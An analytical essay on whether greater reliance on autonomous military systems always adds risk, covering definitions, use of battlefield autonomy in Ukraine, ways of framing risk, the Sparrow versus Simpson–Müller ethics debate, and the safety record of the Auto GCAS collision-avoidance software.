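# Does greater reliance on autonomous military systems always add risk?

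## Autonomous military systems and the claim that they always add risk

An autonomous military system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without a person directing each step. The task may be nonviolent, such as steering an aircraft away from a collision or driving supplies along a road, or it may be the use of force. Armed forces have fielded weapons with autonomous functions for about half a century. Cheap computers and image-recognition software have recently brought such functions to small drones, and governments, soldiers and campaigners now argue over whether handing more tasks to machines makes war more dangerous. A common worry is that greater reliance on autonomous systems always adds risk. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "autonomous", "reliance", "risk" and "always" mean, and people on different sides often define these words differently.

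### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a specific kind of autonomous system, a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense used nearly the same wording in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC adds that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

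Some other governments define autonomous weapons more narrowly. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve official definitions. The British one, from 2018, required a machine "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and no machine at the time had that ability. France stated in 2016 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. China's list of features included the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. A state can use definitions like these to oppose autonomous weapons while building most of what the American definition covers. These definitions also leave no accident record to study, because the machines they describe do not exist. The American and ICRC definitions are more useful for judging risk because they cover weapons that have been in service for years. The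 American definition is still disputed in Washington, however. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

A remotely piloted aircraft meets neither definition if a person flies it and decides when to fire, however far away that person is. The same is true of ground robots. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had taken a Russian position with drones and ground robots, without infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* warns against reading "unmanned" as "autonomous", since people steered the ground robots by remote control in a comparable operation in December 2024.

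Software that only advises commanders is not an autonomous weapon. The US Maven system picks out objects of interest in drone video, and people decide what to do about them. Press reports say Israel's Lavender ranks individuals as possible targets for human approval, while the Israeli military describes it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that critics too often conflate such systems. The main worry with advisory software is that people will defer to it instead of using their own judgement. With a drone that guides itself for the last few seconds of flight, the main worry is whether the guidance works, so a criticism of one system may not apply to the other.

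### Autonomy belongs to functions

A weapon has to move into position, detect objects, select a target and fire, and software may do some of these jobs while people do the rest. Asking whether a whole platform is autonomous is therefore seldom helpful.

| System | Navigating | Detecting | Selecting the target | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, US video-analysis software | does not apply | software | people | people, with other weapons |
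| "Last-mile" attack drone, Ukraine and Russia | pilot, then software for the final seconds | operator, sometimes with software's help | operator | software completes the attack |
| Patriot, US air and missile defence | crew positions the battery | software | software proposes and an operator approves, or software alone under set conditions | operator or software |
| Harpy, Israeli munition that circles and attacks radars | software | software | software, within an area people chose | software |

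Patriot has two positions in its row because its crew can run the same equipment in different ways. Similarly, a small drone that needs an operator to mark the target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that finds its own target. The two may differ only in their software, in which case an inspector could not tell them apart from the outside.

Autonomy does not require modern AI. The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis defence system run on fixed if-then rules, which engineers can trace after a failure. A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, and its behaviour becomes hard to predict in conditions unlike its training. NATO calls rule-based systems "automated" and uses "autonomous" only for systems whose course of action may be unpredictable. Under the definition used here, both kinds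 are autonomous if they act without step-by-step direction, but a good safety record for rule-based systems is weak evidence about the safety of machine-learning systems.

### Reliance, and its extent in 2026

Reliance is how far a force's ability to do a task depends on the system, including what happens if the system is lost. Use is how often the system does the task. A brigade that sends a robot vehicle out with supplies every day relies on it little if it keeps trucks and drivers that could take over tomorrow. A warship might go a whole deployment without firing its Phalanx, an automatic close-range gun, and still depend on it to stop a missile that has got past all its other defences.

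The test of a force's reliance on a system is what the force can still do without it, and how soon. In February 2026, SpaceX cut off the Starlink satellite terminals that Russian troops had been using without authorisation, and Russia then relied more on networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals, Hindustan Times reports. Starlink is a communications service, not an autonomous system, but the same test applies to autonomous systems.

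The fullest public information on current use comes from the war in Ukraine. Both armies now routinely fly drones with last-mile autonomy, in which an operator designates a target and software keeps the drone locked on to it after jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but Ukraine is a party to the war, and the scale of the increase is hard to judge without the starting number. In 2024, according to The Decoder, Ukraine procured 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the roughly two million drones of all kinds it produced that year. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, though these missions were unmanned and not necessarily autonomous.

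Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer, and the evidence on them has changed within the year. The same April article reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, had found no fully autonomous weapons on the Ukrainian battlefield. In June, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described drones in Ukraine as increasingly able to choose targets when jamming prevents human control. In August, the New York Times published its investigation of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July, apparently after choosing its own target.

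In the United States, the official position is that people remain in charge. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The US has used Phalanx and Patriot for decades, so this is true only if "AI" excludes weapons that run on fixed rules. Pentagon plans go further than current practice. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, and allows that the speed of future war may require fully autonomous ones. In June the Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production to fly alongside crewed fighters, with a goal of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By late September it had received two for experiments. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines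 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on guidance for setting up a command for such forces. British officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets.

None of this measures reliance. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through its autonomy review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and state television is the only source for China's display of more than 200 drones under one soldier's control. We can make a rough judgement about Ukraine. Jamming defeats so many radio-controlled drones that guidance without a link has become valuable to both armies, but they also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Both armies therefore use last-mile autonomy routinely but probably rely on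 it only in part.

Treaty law has not kept up with these developments. In November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN framework for restricting particular arms, gave an expert group two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

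### Risk, and three meanings of "always"

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The 2012 directive included both in its stated aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". For example, one system could have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an error that kills two people, and another a 1-in-100,000 chance of an error that kills two hundred. Both have an expected loss of 0.002 deaths a year, but a government may reasonably fear the second system more because its failure would be a catastrophe.

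Every weapon carries some risk. An autonomous system adds risk only if the realistic alternative, usually people doing the same task with existing equipment, would have done less harm.

"Always" can then mean at least three things.

- **Every use.** Each additional use of an autonomous system leaves risk higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a universal claim, so one sound counterexample defeats it. To be sound, the example has to compare the machine with what the force would really have done instead, on the same task, and count the harm to everyone affected.
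- **On balance.** Some uses lower risk, but the total goes up. A single success does not refute this, and a single accident does not prove it. If a weapon halves the harm done per strike and its convenience leads to three times as many strikes, total harm rises by half, even though every individual strike has become safer.
- **No offset.** Autonomy brings in a risk of such a kind that no benefit can make up for it, whatever the totals show. Casualty figures cannot settle this. The dispute is over whether any risk has that standing, and why.

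A defender of autonomy who gives a good counterexample has therefore won only the first argument, and most of the serious disagreement is about the other two.

### Who holds which view

The clearest denial of the every-use claim comes from Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*. Lawrence Lewis wrote it at CNA, a US research centre working under a Navy contract, though the paper carries a notice that the opinions are his own. He holds that handing a task to AI or an autonomous system does not raise the risk in every setting, compared with leaving it to a person's judgement. (He also uses "reliance" differently, for the willingness to use a technology.)

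Lewis points out that soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen made decisions that killed civilians by mistake, so he does not expect a machine to be perfect. He adopts a standard from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller: the machine should pose no more risk to civilians than a human soldier would. Whether it can meet that standard depends on the setting. Software can easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but it may fail to tell an insurgent without a uniform from a resident holding a gun in self-defence. Lewis would therefore certify the system for the first setting and keep it out of the second. He adds that planning, rules of engagement and training also shape each use of force, well before a weapon is fired. If a state could show that autonomous systems lower the risk to civilians in some context, he thinks the law of war might even oblige it to use them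 there.

Lewis mainly argues that lower risk is possible. He offers no dataset comparing autonomous weapons with people on the same task, and he presents the humanitarian benefits as things AI *could* do. He also lists dangers, including lost communications, the absence of an operator who could override a mistake, and software that behaves differently in the field than in testing.

Critics who expect more accidents and civilian harm emphasize those same dangers. ARI argues that the conditions that make autonomy useful (speed, large numbers of targets and broken communications) are also those in which current AI is most fragile and a person is least able to step in. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the US defence secretary in June about the risk to American troops, allies and partners from a hurried revision of Directive 3000.09. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating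 the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield pressure will completely remove humans from targeting decisions. Taddeo and Blanchard report that several scholars also think leaders may go to war more readily when they need not overcome the objections of soldiers or voters, and that a weaker side facing such weapons may turn more often to insurgency and terrorism.

Most of these claims are about risk on balance. The remedies proposed by ARI and the ICRC would not make sense as responses to the belief that every use adds risk. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, but exempts defensive systems that don't have time to wait. The ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

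Another objection concerns dignity rather than risk. Asaro, Sharkey, Sparrow and others hold that a machine's decision to kill violates the dignity of the person it kills, and Taddeo and Blanchard stress that better technology does not resolve this. If the objection is right, every such killing violates dignity, even one that hits a lawful target and harms nobody else. The objection becomes a no-offset claim about risk only if one counts that violation as a harm.

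A related objection is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. Lewis replies that investigators would trace responsibility up the chain of command, as they do after a cruise missile goes astray, and would hold responsible a decision-maker who could have anticipated the fault. This reply works well for a weapon with traceable rules, but it is less convincing for a learned model whose designers cannot reliably foresee its failures, since there may then be no one who could have anticipated the fault.

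## Choosing whose risk to count and what to compare it with

Before gathering any data, a force that wants to compare the risk of an autonomous system with an alternative has to choose the alternative, whose deaths and injuries to count, what period to cover, and whether to judge by the average or the worst case. Two careful analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same accident reports because they made these choices differently.

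### The baseline

Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly kills 8 civilians in every 100 strikes. It is safer for civilians than infantry and artillery if they would have killed 12 while attacking the same targets, but more dangerous than remotely piloted drones if those would have killed 5. With a perfect crew or a cancelled mission, no civilians would have died, so the weapon adds 8 deaths compared with either.

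Writers on autonomous weapons have picked different baselines. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the machine with an all-human army. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that states must deploy autonomous weapons once these obey the laws of war as well as the average drone with a human operator. Lewis suggests recording how autonomous systems perform and comparing the results with those of existing systems in which people make the decisions. Robert Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, comes closest to using a perfect crew as the baseline.

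It may take some work to identify what an army would realistically do without an autonomous system. Crewed equipment improves too, so next year's uncrewed truck should be compared with next year's crewed truck, including any armour the army is about to buy. If commanders would not have risked a crew on a mission, the realistic alternative is no mission, and every death during the uncrewed mission is an extra death. A comparison with a perfect crew can't measure the change in risk because no army can send one, although a perfect crew may still be the right moral standard.

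### The people counted

The narrowest count covers only a force's own troops, and by that count almost any uncrewed system appears to reduce risk. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues use a much wider count in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They include civilians near the fighting, combatants, nearby troops who have no part in controlling the weapon, and the people who supply and maintain it, as well as bridges, power plants and groundwater. People from third states may also be in danger. Sparrow mentions peacekeepers, neutral troops and foreign warships passing through the area.

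A count of deaths leaves out some harms. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on drone warfare in places such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the constant threat overhead led some children to stop going to school and raised the rate of miscarriages. A post on the Blog of the APA counts the psychological harm and moral guilt that a force's own pilots and soldiers suffer, which autonomy would reduce. Including nonfatal harm can therefore strengthen the case for or against autonomy, and the analyst needs some rule for weighing it against deaths.

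The hardest question is whether to count the risk to enemy combatants. On the conventional view they have no complaint against being attacked, and Simpson and Müller adopt this view for simplicity. But some enemy soldiers should still be counted, because the laws of war protect those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Sparrow thinks a machine would struggle to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. Revisionist just war theorists would count many more, since they hold that soldiers who resist an unjust attack keep their right not to be killed. Justice Everywhere's *Causal Contribution in War* notes that, awkwardly, this view may also leave some civilians without that right, since it doesn't base the right simply on whether someone is a soldier or a civilian. A military analyst can't resolve this disagreement, but can report the risk to each group separately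 so that readers can apply their own view.

### The formula, applied to supply trucks

Once an analyst has chosen a baseline and a list of groups, the calculation is simple:

**Total risk = the sum, over all groups, of (uses × probability of harm per use × severity)**

"Uses" means the number of trips, missions or engagements in the period. Probability is the chance that one use harms someone in the group, and severity is the average harm when that happens, measured here in deaths.

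A hypothetical army's crewed trucks make 1,000 supply trips a month. On average, an attack or crash kills both people in the cab on two of those trips, and a truck kills a civilian on one, so four crew members and one civilian die each month. The army then switches to uncrewed trucks for the same trips. No crew members die, but an average of 0.5 staff a month die while recovering broken-down vehicles. Civilian deaths rise to 1.5 a month, perhaps because the software is slower than a driver to detect a child near the road.

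| | Crewed, 1,000 trips | Uncrewed, 1,000 trips | Uncrewed, 3,000 trips | Break-even number of trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew and recovery staff | 4 deaths | 0.5 | 1.5 | 8,000 |
| Civilians | 1 death | 1.5 | 4.5 | about 670 |
| Everyone | 5 deaths | 2 | 6 | 2,500 |

At 1,000 trips, total deaths fall from 5 to 2, although civilian deaths rise by half. Total deaths return to 5 at 2,500 trips, and reach 6 if the army triples the number of trips because it no longer has to risk drivers. Whether forces really do more when the risk to their own people falls is an empirical question. The army's own people remain safer until trips increase eightfold, so a commander who watches only their deaths would have no reason to stop at 2,500. Civilians are worse off unless trips fall by at least a third.

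The formula gives a soldier's life and a civilian's life the same weight. Some people would weigh them differently, but at 1,000 trips, the uncrewed trucks do worse only if one civilian death counts for more than seven deaths among the army's own people.

The choice of baseline also affects the last comparison. The uncrewed trucks saved 9 people only if the army would otherwise have sent drivers out 3,000 times, which would have led to 15 deaths rather than 6. If the army would have stopped at 1,000 crewed trips, the uncrewed trucks led to one more death than those trips would have.

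We also need to count what the trucks deliver. The 2,000 extra trips might bring blood to a field hospital or food to a town under siege. Total deaths rose by one a month, so the extra deliveries would make up for that if they saved one life a month. Ammunition is harder to assess because it may protect some people and kill others. If uncrewed trucks break down more often than crewed ones, any deaths from missed deliveries count against them.

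Very different dangers can produce the same average. The additional 0.5 civilian deaths a month might mean that the trucks run over one more person every two months. Or the trucks might be as safe for civilians as crewed ones, except that once in ten years a fuel truck rolls into a crowded market and kills 60 people, which also averages 0.5 deaths a month. A one-year trial would have about a nine-in-ten chance of missing the disaster, and would then find no increase in civilian deaths. An analyst should therefore report tail risk, the chance of rare outcomes far worse than the average, alongside the average. How much tail risk to accept depends on what Blanchard and colleagues call a community's risk appetite.

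A short trial can also mislead because crews and engineers may learn to prevent the early accidents, and the enemy may learn to counter tactics that worked at first. Simpson and Müller expect enemy soldiers to find out quickly which camouflage and tactics work against a new machine.

### Moving risk from soldiers to civilians

The uncrewed trucks lower the total partly by moving danger from drivers to people on the road. This is a risk transfer, which lowers risk for one group by raising it for another. Many people object to risk transfers even when fewer people die.

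Simpson and Müller explain the objection with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy would halve everyone's risk, reducing expected deaths to 20. A second would cut the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raise it for the remaining million to 1 in 100,000, reducing expected deaths to 11. The second policy leads to fewer deaths, but it makes a million people worse off for the benefit of the rest. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes risk must take reasonable precautions for the safety of *each* person affected, and must be able to justify the result to each of them. The second policy would be hard to justify to the million people whose risk it raises.

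The uncrewed trucks have the same problem. An army could respond by giving up some of what it gained, for example by having the trucks drive slowly through villages. If that cut civilian deaths from 1.5 to 0.9 a month, civilians would be safer than they were with crewed trucks, as long as the number of trips did not grow by more than about a ninth. Anyone checking this should look at particular groups of civilians, because moving the trucks from a main road to a village street may put the villagers in more danger even if the national figure stays the same.

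### How safe for civilians is safe enough?

Whether a transfer like this is ever acceptable depends on what an army owes to civilians. Sparrow's answer for autonomous weapons differs from Simpson and Müller's.

Sparrow is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks that machines may one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and that this would be a strong reason to use them. Sparrow's counterargument, for which he gives credit to Daniel Brunstetter and George Lucas, goes roughly like this:

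1. An innocent life is at stake whenever an army risks a deliberate or negligent attack on a civilian.
2. Human soldiers have both the power and the freedom to refrain from such attacks. It is therefore reasonable to demand perfect compliance from them, even though they seldom achieve it.
3. Doing better than other soldiers is no excuse. Someone who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that others kill three.
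4. So an army can't justify sending a machine that it expects to make unlawful attacks by pointing out that soldiers make more of them, unless the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

Sparrow writes only that "it might be argued" that the standard is perfection, and he later accepts that targeting problems probably don't rule out the weapon in settings where the risk of error is low. In practice, then, he asks for near-perfect discrimination between lawful and unlawful targets. He thinks this may be possible against tanks, ships and aircraft in a limited area, though not in a city.

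Lewis replies that soldiers in recent wars have fallen well short of perfection, but Sparrow already grants this in the second step of the argument, so the reply doesn't refute it. I think the problem is in the fourth step.

A soldier can choose not to shoot a civilian, but a commander deciding between infantry and machines can't rule out mistakes with either. If expecting some wrongful killings were enough to forbid sending the machines, it would seem to forbid sending the infantry too. Sparrow could answer that soldiers are responsible for their own crimes, whereas whoever sends a machine is responsible for its errors. This answer is somewhat persuasive for deliberate crimes but much less so for honest mistakes, which a commander can predict in either case.

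Simpson and Müller draw on the engineering idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that a system ought to reach given what it costs, what it is worth, and who suffers if it fails. A bridge must carry its rated load, but it need not survive a flood that comes once in 300 years. For some products, a single failure can't show whether they meet the standard. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000, we have to look at many patients to know whether it stays within that limit. Likewise, a single attack on the wrong person can't show whether a weapon meets its tolerance level.

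Simpson and Müller then ask whether autonomous weapons should be tolerated only if they are perfect. The argument for requiring perfection is that civilians on the other side never agreed to the risk and get nothing in return. Simpson and Müller reply that those civilians do benefit if the weapons are safer than soldiers, because the risk should be compared with that of the same war fought by human soldiers, not with peacetime. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that floods. The dam adds the risk of a burst, but the villagers are still better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

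In their view, it doesn't matter that the attacking army's soldiers gain more than the civilians do. They imagine a policy that removes all risk for half of a population and reduces it for the other half. An equal reduction might be fairer if it were available, but rejecting the unequal policy would leave people in danger for the sake of equality.

This leads to two requirements. The risk to civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human force, which is the standard Lewis adopted, and it must be as low as is technologically feasible. An army that could build a safer weapon must therefore not settle for one that is only slightly safer than its infantry.

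The dam is an imperfect analogy because rain causes the flood, whereas the attacking army causes the baseline risk itself and could remove it by not attacking. Sparrow makes a similar point about consent in reply to Brian Williams, who has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to the Pakistani army's operations, which were far more destructive. Sparrow answers that people who must choose between two threats to their lives are not freely consenting to either. Simpson and Müller's argument doesn't require actual consent, but their baseline is convincing only if the army would have fought without the machines and was entitled to do so.

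### A weapon that saves soldiers and kills a few more civilians

Suppose an army can take a town with infantry, losing 100 soldiers and wrongly killing 20 civilians. With autonomous weapons, it would lose 10 soldiers and wrongly kill 22 civilians. Total deaths would fall from 120 to 32. The table shows the result of applying each standard to this case and to two variants in which fewer civilians die.

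| Civilians wrongly killed (20 with infantry) | Total deaths | Simpson and Müller | Near-perfect discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | lower | fails | fails |
| 18 | lower | passes if no feasible weapon would do better | fails |
| almost none | lower | passes if no feasible weapon would do better | passes |

Sparrow agrees with Simpson and Müller about the original case, despite the 90 soldiers saved. They disagree about a machine that is better than soldiers but still makes a fair number of mistakes, which may well be the more common case.

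Some people will find it hard to accept that two additional civilian deaths outweigh 90 soldiers' lives. According to Simpson and Müller, Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin have defended tactics that protect soldiers at some cost to the other side's civilians, while Avishai Margalit, Michael Walzer and others have rejected them. Simpson and Müller side with the critics but accept that if Kasher and Yadlin are right, some weapons that increase the danger to civilians would be permissible. In practice, an army that has saved 90 soldiers can usually use some of that advantage to protect civilians, for example by giving more warning or advancing more slowly, and the requirement to make the risk as low as feasible supports doing so.

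Simpson and Müller's test seems more useful for a commander or procurement official choosing between real options. Sparrow's standard is better suited to judging the conduct of an individual soldier, who can always hold fire. Both arguments were about weapons, and only part of them applies to trucks. A truck that hits a pedestrian has not selected a target, but its owner has still put that pedestrian at risk, so Simpson and Müller's comparison applies. The uncrewed trucks fail that comparison, with 1.5 civilian deaths instead of 1.

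### Objections that a lower death count does not answer

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the weapons killed far fewer people. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) is about whom we should hold responsible when such a weapon is involved in an atrocity. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have made clear that they want to surrender. The designers built it to learn and act in ways they could not predict. The commander did not order the attack and could not control it, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that an army must not use weapons likely to kill in this way.

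If he is right, it doesn't help to show that the aircraft commits one atrocity where human pilots would have committed ten, because nobody can be held responsible for that one. A defender of the aircraft has to show either that somebody is responsible or that a killing can sometimes be justified when nobody is.

Simpson and Müller compare an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who may not be fully responsible for a killing. The adults who armed the child certainly are. Likewise, those who deploy a weapon that isn't competent to do its job are responsible for what it does. Simpson and Müller still accept a smaller gap in responsibility. If a regulator properly allows a weapon to attack one civilian by mistake for every 100 combatants, and the engineers and commanders all do their jobs, nobody is to blame for that one civilian's death, just as nobody is to blame when an extraordinary flood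 destroys a sound bridge. They think this is tolerable as long as the weapon meets their conditions on risk. Someone who believes that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful killing in war will disagree, and casualty figures can't settle that disagreement.

Sparrow builds the objection from dignity on Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, which requires some relationship between the attacker and the target. If a machine chooses the target, it seems that no one has decided whether this person should live or die. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* explains that the objection concerns what people owe one another, not whether death by robot is more horrible than death by gunfire. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, expects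 software that scores targets to reduce mistakes and innocent deaths, but still insists that a human must judge who may be attacked and how much force is proportionate.

Sparrow acknowledges that we could regard the robot as a tool, in which case the officer who launches it does the killing. Officers already fire cruise missiles at people they can't identify, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. He therefore appeals to convention. What counts as respectful treatment depends partly on shared attitudes, and a survey found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He compares killing by robots to mutilating a corpse, which causes the dead person no suffering but is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses.

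*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is "illusory". It adds that where an army may send soldiers, sending autonomous weapons that would kill fewer civilians is compatible with respect. The paper therefore does consider the death count, but only after an argument about what respect requires. Simpson and Müller expect the public's aversion to fade as robots become familiar, much as people got used to artillery and self-checkout machines. Sparrow suspects that outrage will grow instead, though he admits that his argument would no longer hold if attitudes changed.

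The argument from convention is the weaker version, since it depends on opinion polls and could stop holding if opinion changes. The version in which the machine itself does the killing would last longer, but it is hard to defend for a weapon that merely follows its programming. Neither version applies to a supply truck or a collision-avoidance system, because these don't choose anyone to kill. For weapons, meeting a standard of risk is not enough by itself, and Simpson and Müller describe their own conditions as necessary but not sufficient.

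## Accidents and losses among a force's own personnel

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented in cloud, spend too long looking for another jet, or pass out when a hard turn drains the blood from their heads. According to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, these crashes account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software designed to prevent them, is probably the best evidence that an autonomous system can make the force that uses it safer.

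### How Auto GCAS prevents a crash

Auto GCAS runs in the background while the pilot flies. On the F-16 it works like this:

1. The software predicts the jet's path from its sensors and compares it with stored terrain data, according to Defence Blog.
2. It does nothing while the pilot still has time to recover.
3. When the predicted path touches the ground ahead and only an immediate pull-up will avoid a crash, the software takes the controls. It rolls the jet upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity, until the path is clear, as Air Force Reserve Command explains.
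4. It gives control back once the jet is on a safe path, says Lockheed Martin (2019), which helped develop the system. The pilot can also override it.

The software waits in step 2 because fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose, and stepping in early would spoil attacks and training flights. Waiting leaves little room for error, though, if the terrain data or the predicted path is wrong. Pilots resisted the system at first, partly because they feared nuisance alerts and partly because they didn't want to give up control, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. Many changed their minds after the system saved its first life, a few weeks after installation.

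The F-22 has a simpler version, in which the pilot sets a minimum altitude and the software treats it as the ground. In June 2020 an F-22 pilot over Alaska was concentrating on a display in poor visibility, rolled most of the way upside down and began to dive. The software took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and about 600 mph, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. In two other incidents that year, the pilots had passed out. They came round during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that they would have been too late on their own.

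### How many pilots it has saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (undated) gives the latest official count of what the system has saved since September 2014, which is 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin claimed slightly more, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, when it announced a contract to fit the system to Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Before the system entered service, officials predicted it would save 10 people, 14 aircraft and $530 million over the remaining life of the F-16, DefenceTalk reported. It has already saved more people than they predicted.

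The Air Force Research Laboratory had already counted 11 pilots saved by July 2020, and the total has grown by only one or two since. We can't tell why from the counts alone. Pilots may now fly fewer hours or make fewer mistakes, or investigators may still be reviewing some cases.

Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. The Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents, but Lockheed Martin accepts only the one in Alaska, citing an analysis by a Pentagon safety office. In one of the disputed cases, over the Gulf of Mexico in 2016, the software sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft himself. The Safety Center thinks he would otherwise have hit the water or gone below the 1,000-foot floor, but going below the floor is not a crash. Even if the alert did save him, it was a warning and not an autonomous recovery.

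Crash rates from before and after 2014 would be better evidence than a count of saves, but neither the laboratory nor Lockheed Martin gives them with its count. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died by flying into the ground or sea in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun fitting the system. Two deaths in two months show that the danger was real, but they are too few to give a reliable rate.

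The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 crashes it was designed for. If that is right, and Weber's percentages hold for the whole F-16 fleet, fitting it to every F-16 would prevent about three-quarters of pilot deaths but only about a quarter of aircraft losses. The other losses have causes that the software doesn't address. For example, *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that an F-16 crashed near homes in September 2026 after a possible bird strike. Another pilot in the formation said on the radio that the bird had knocked out the engine. Auto GCAS can pull the nose up, but it can't replace lost thrust.

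Some jets also lack the software. In 2022 it was on all active F-22s and nearly all the Air Force's F-35As, but on only about two-thirds of its F-16s. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026), an Air Force caption from April 2026, describes the F-16 system as still being expanded and upgraded. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Air Force testers have also kept working on fixes for problems found in the field. The counts of saves do not include how often the software has pulled a jet up needlessly.

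Even so, the comparison is unusually straightforward, because the realistic alternative to a jet with Auto GCAS is the same jet and pilot without it. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of surviving without help. People on the ground benefit too, since fewer jets crash. Unless needless pull-ups have caused uncounted deaths, Auto GCAS disproves the claim that every use of an autonomous system adds risk. The Air Force also doesn't rely on it much in the sense used here. If the software failed, pilots would be no worse off than they were in 2013, provided they hadn't become careless because they expected it to save them.

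### Robots that take a soldier's place

Ground robots protect people more simply, by going where a soldier would otherwise go. Bomb-disposal teams have used them since the 1970s, when the British Army sent a small remote-controlled vehicle called the Wheelbarrow towards suspected bombs in Northern Ireland. We can't count every wrecked robot as a life saved, because without a robot the team might have waited, blown up the bomb from a distance or left it alone.

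Ukraine now uses ground robots on a much larger scale, mainly to carry ammunition, food and water to the front and to bring back the wounded and the dead. They carry loads of about 200 to 300 kg, according to *Ukrainian forces have carried out over 66,000 missions using ground robotic systems* (Konyk, 2026). The table's 2025 figures come from *Ukraine's Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (Kabachynskyi, 2026), which got them from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative. The 2026 figures come from *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

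| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,931 |
| December 2025 | 5,251 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| July 2026 | 19,969 |

By 20 August the total for 2026 had passed 100,000 missions. Much of the growth came from more units getting robots. The number of units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May (Hubina, 2026, *Ukrainian defence ministry reports over 50,000 ground drone missions*). That works out at about 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May, so the average unit was not using its robots more often.

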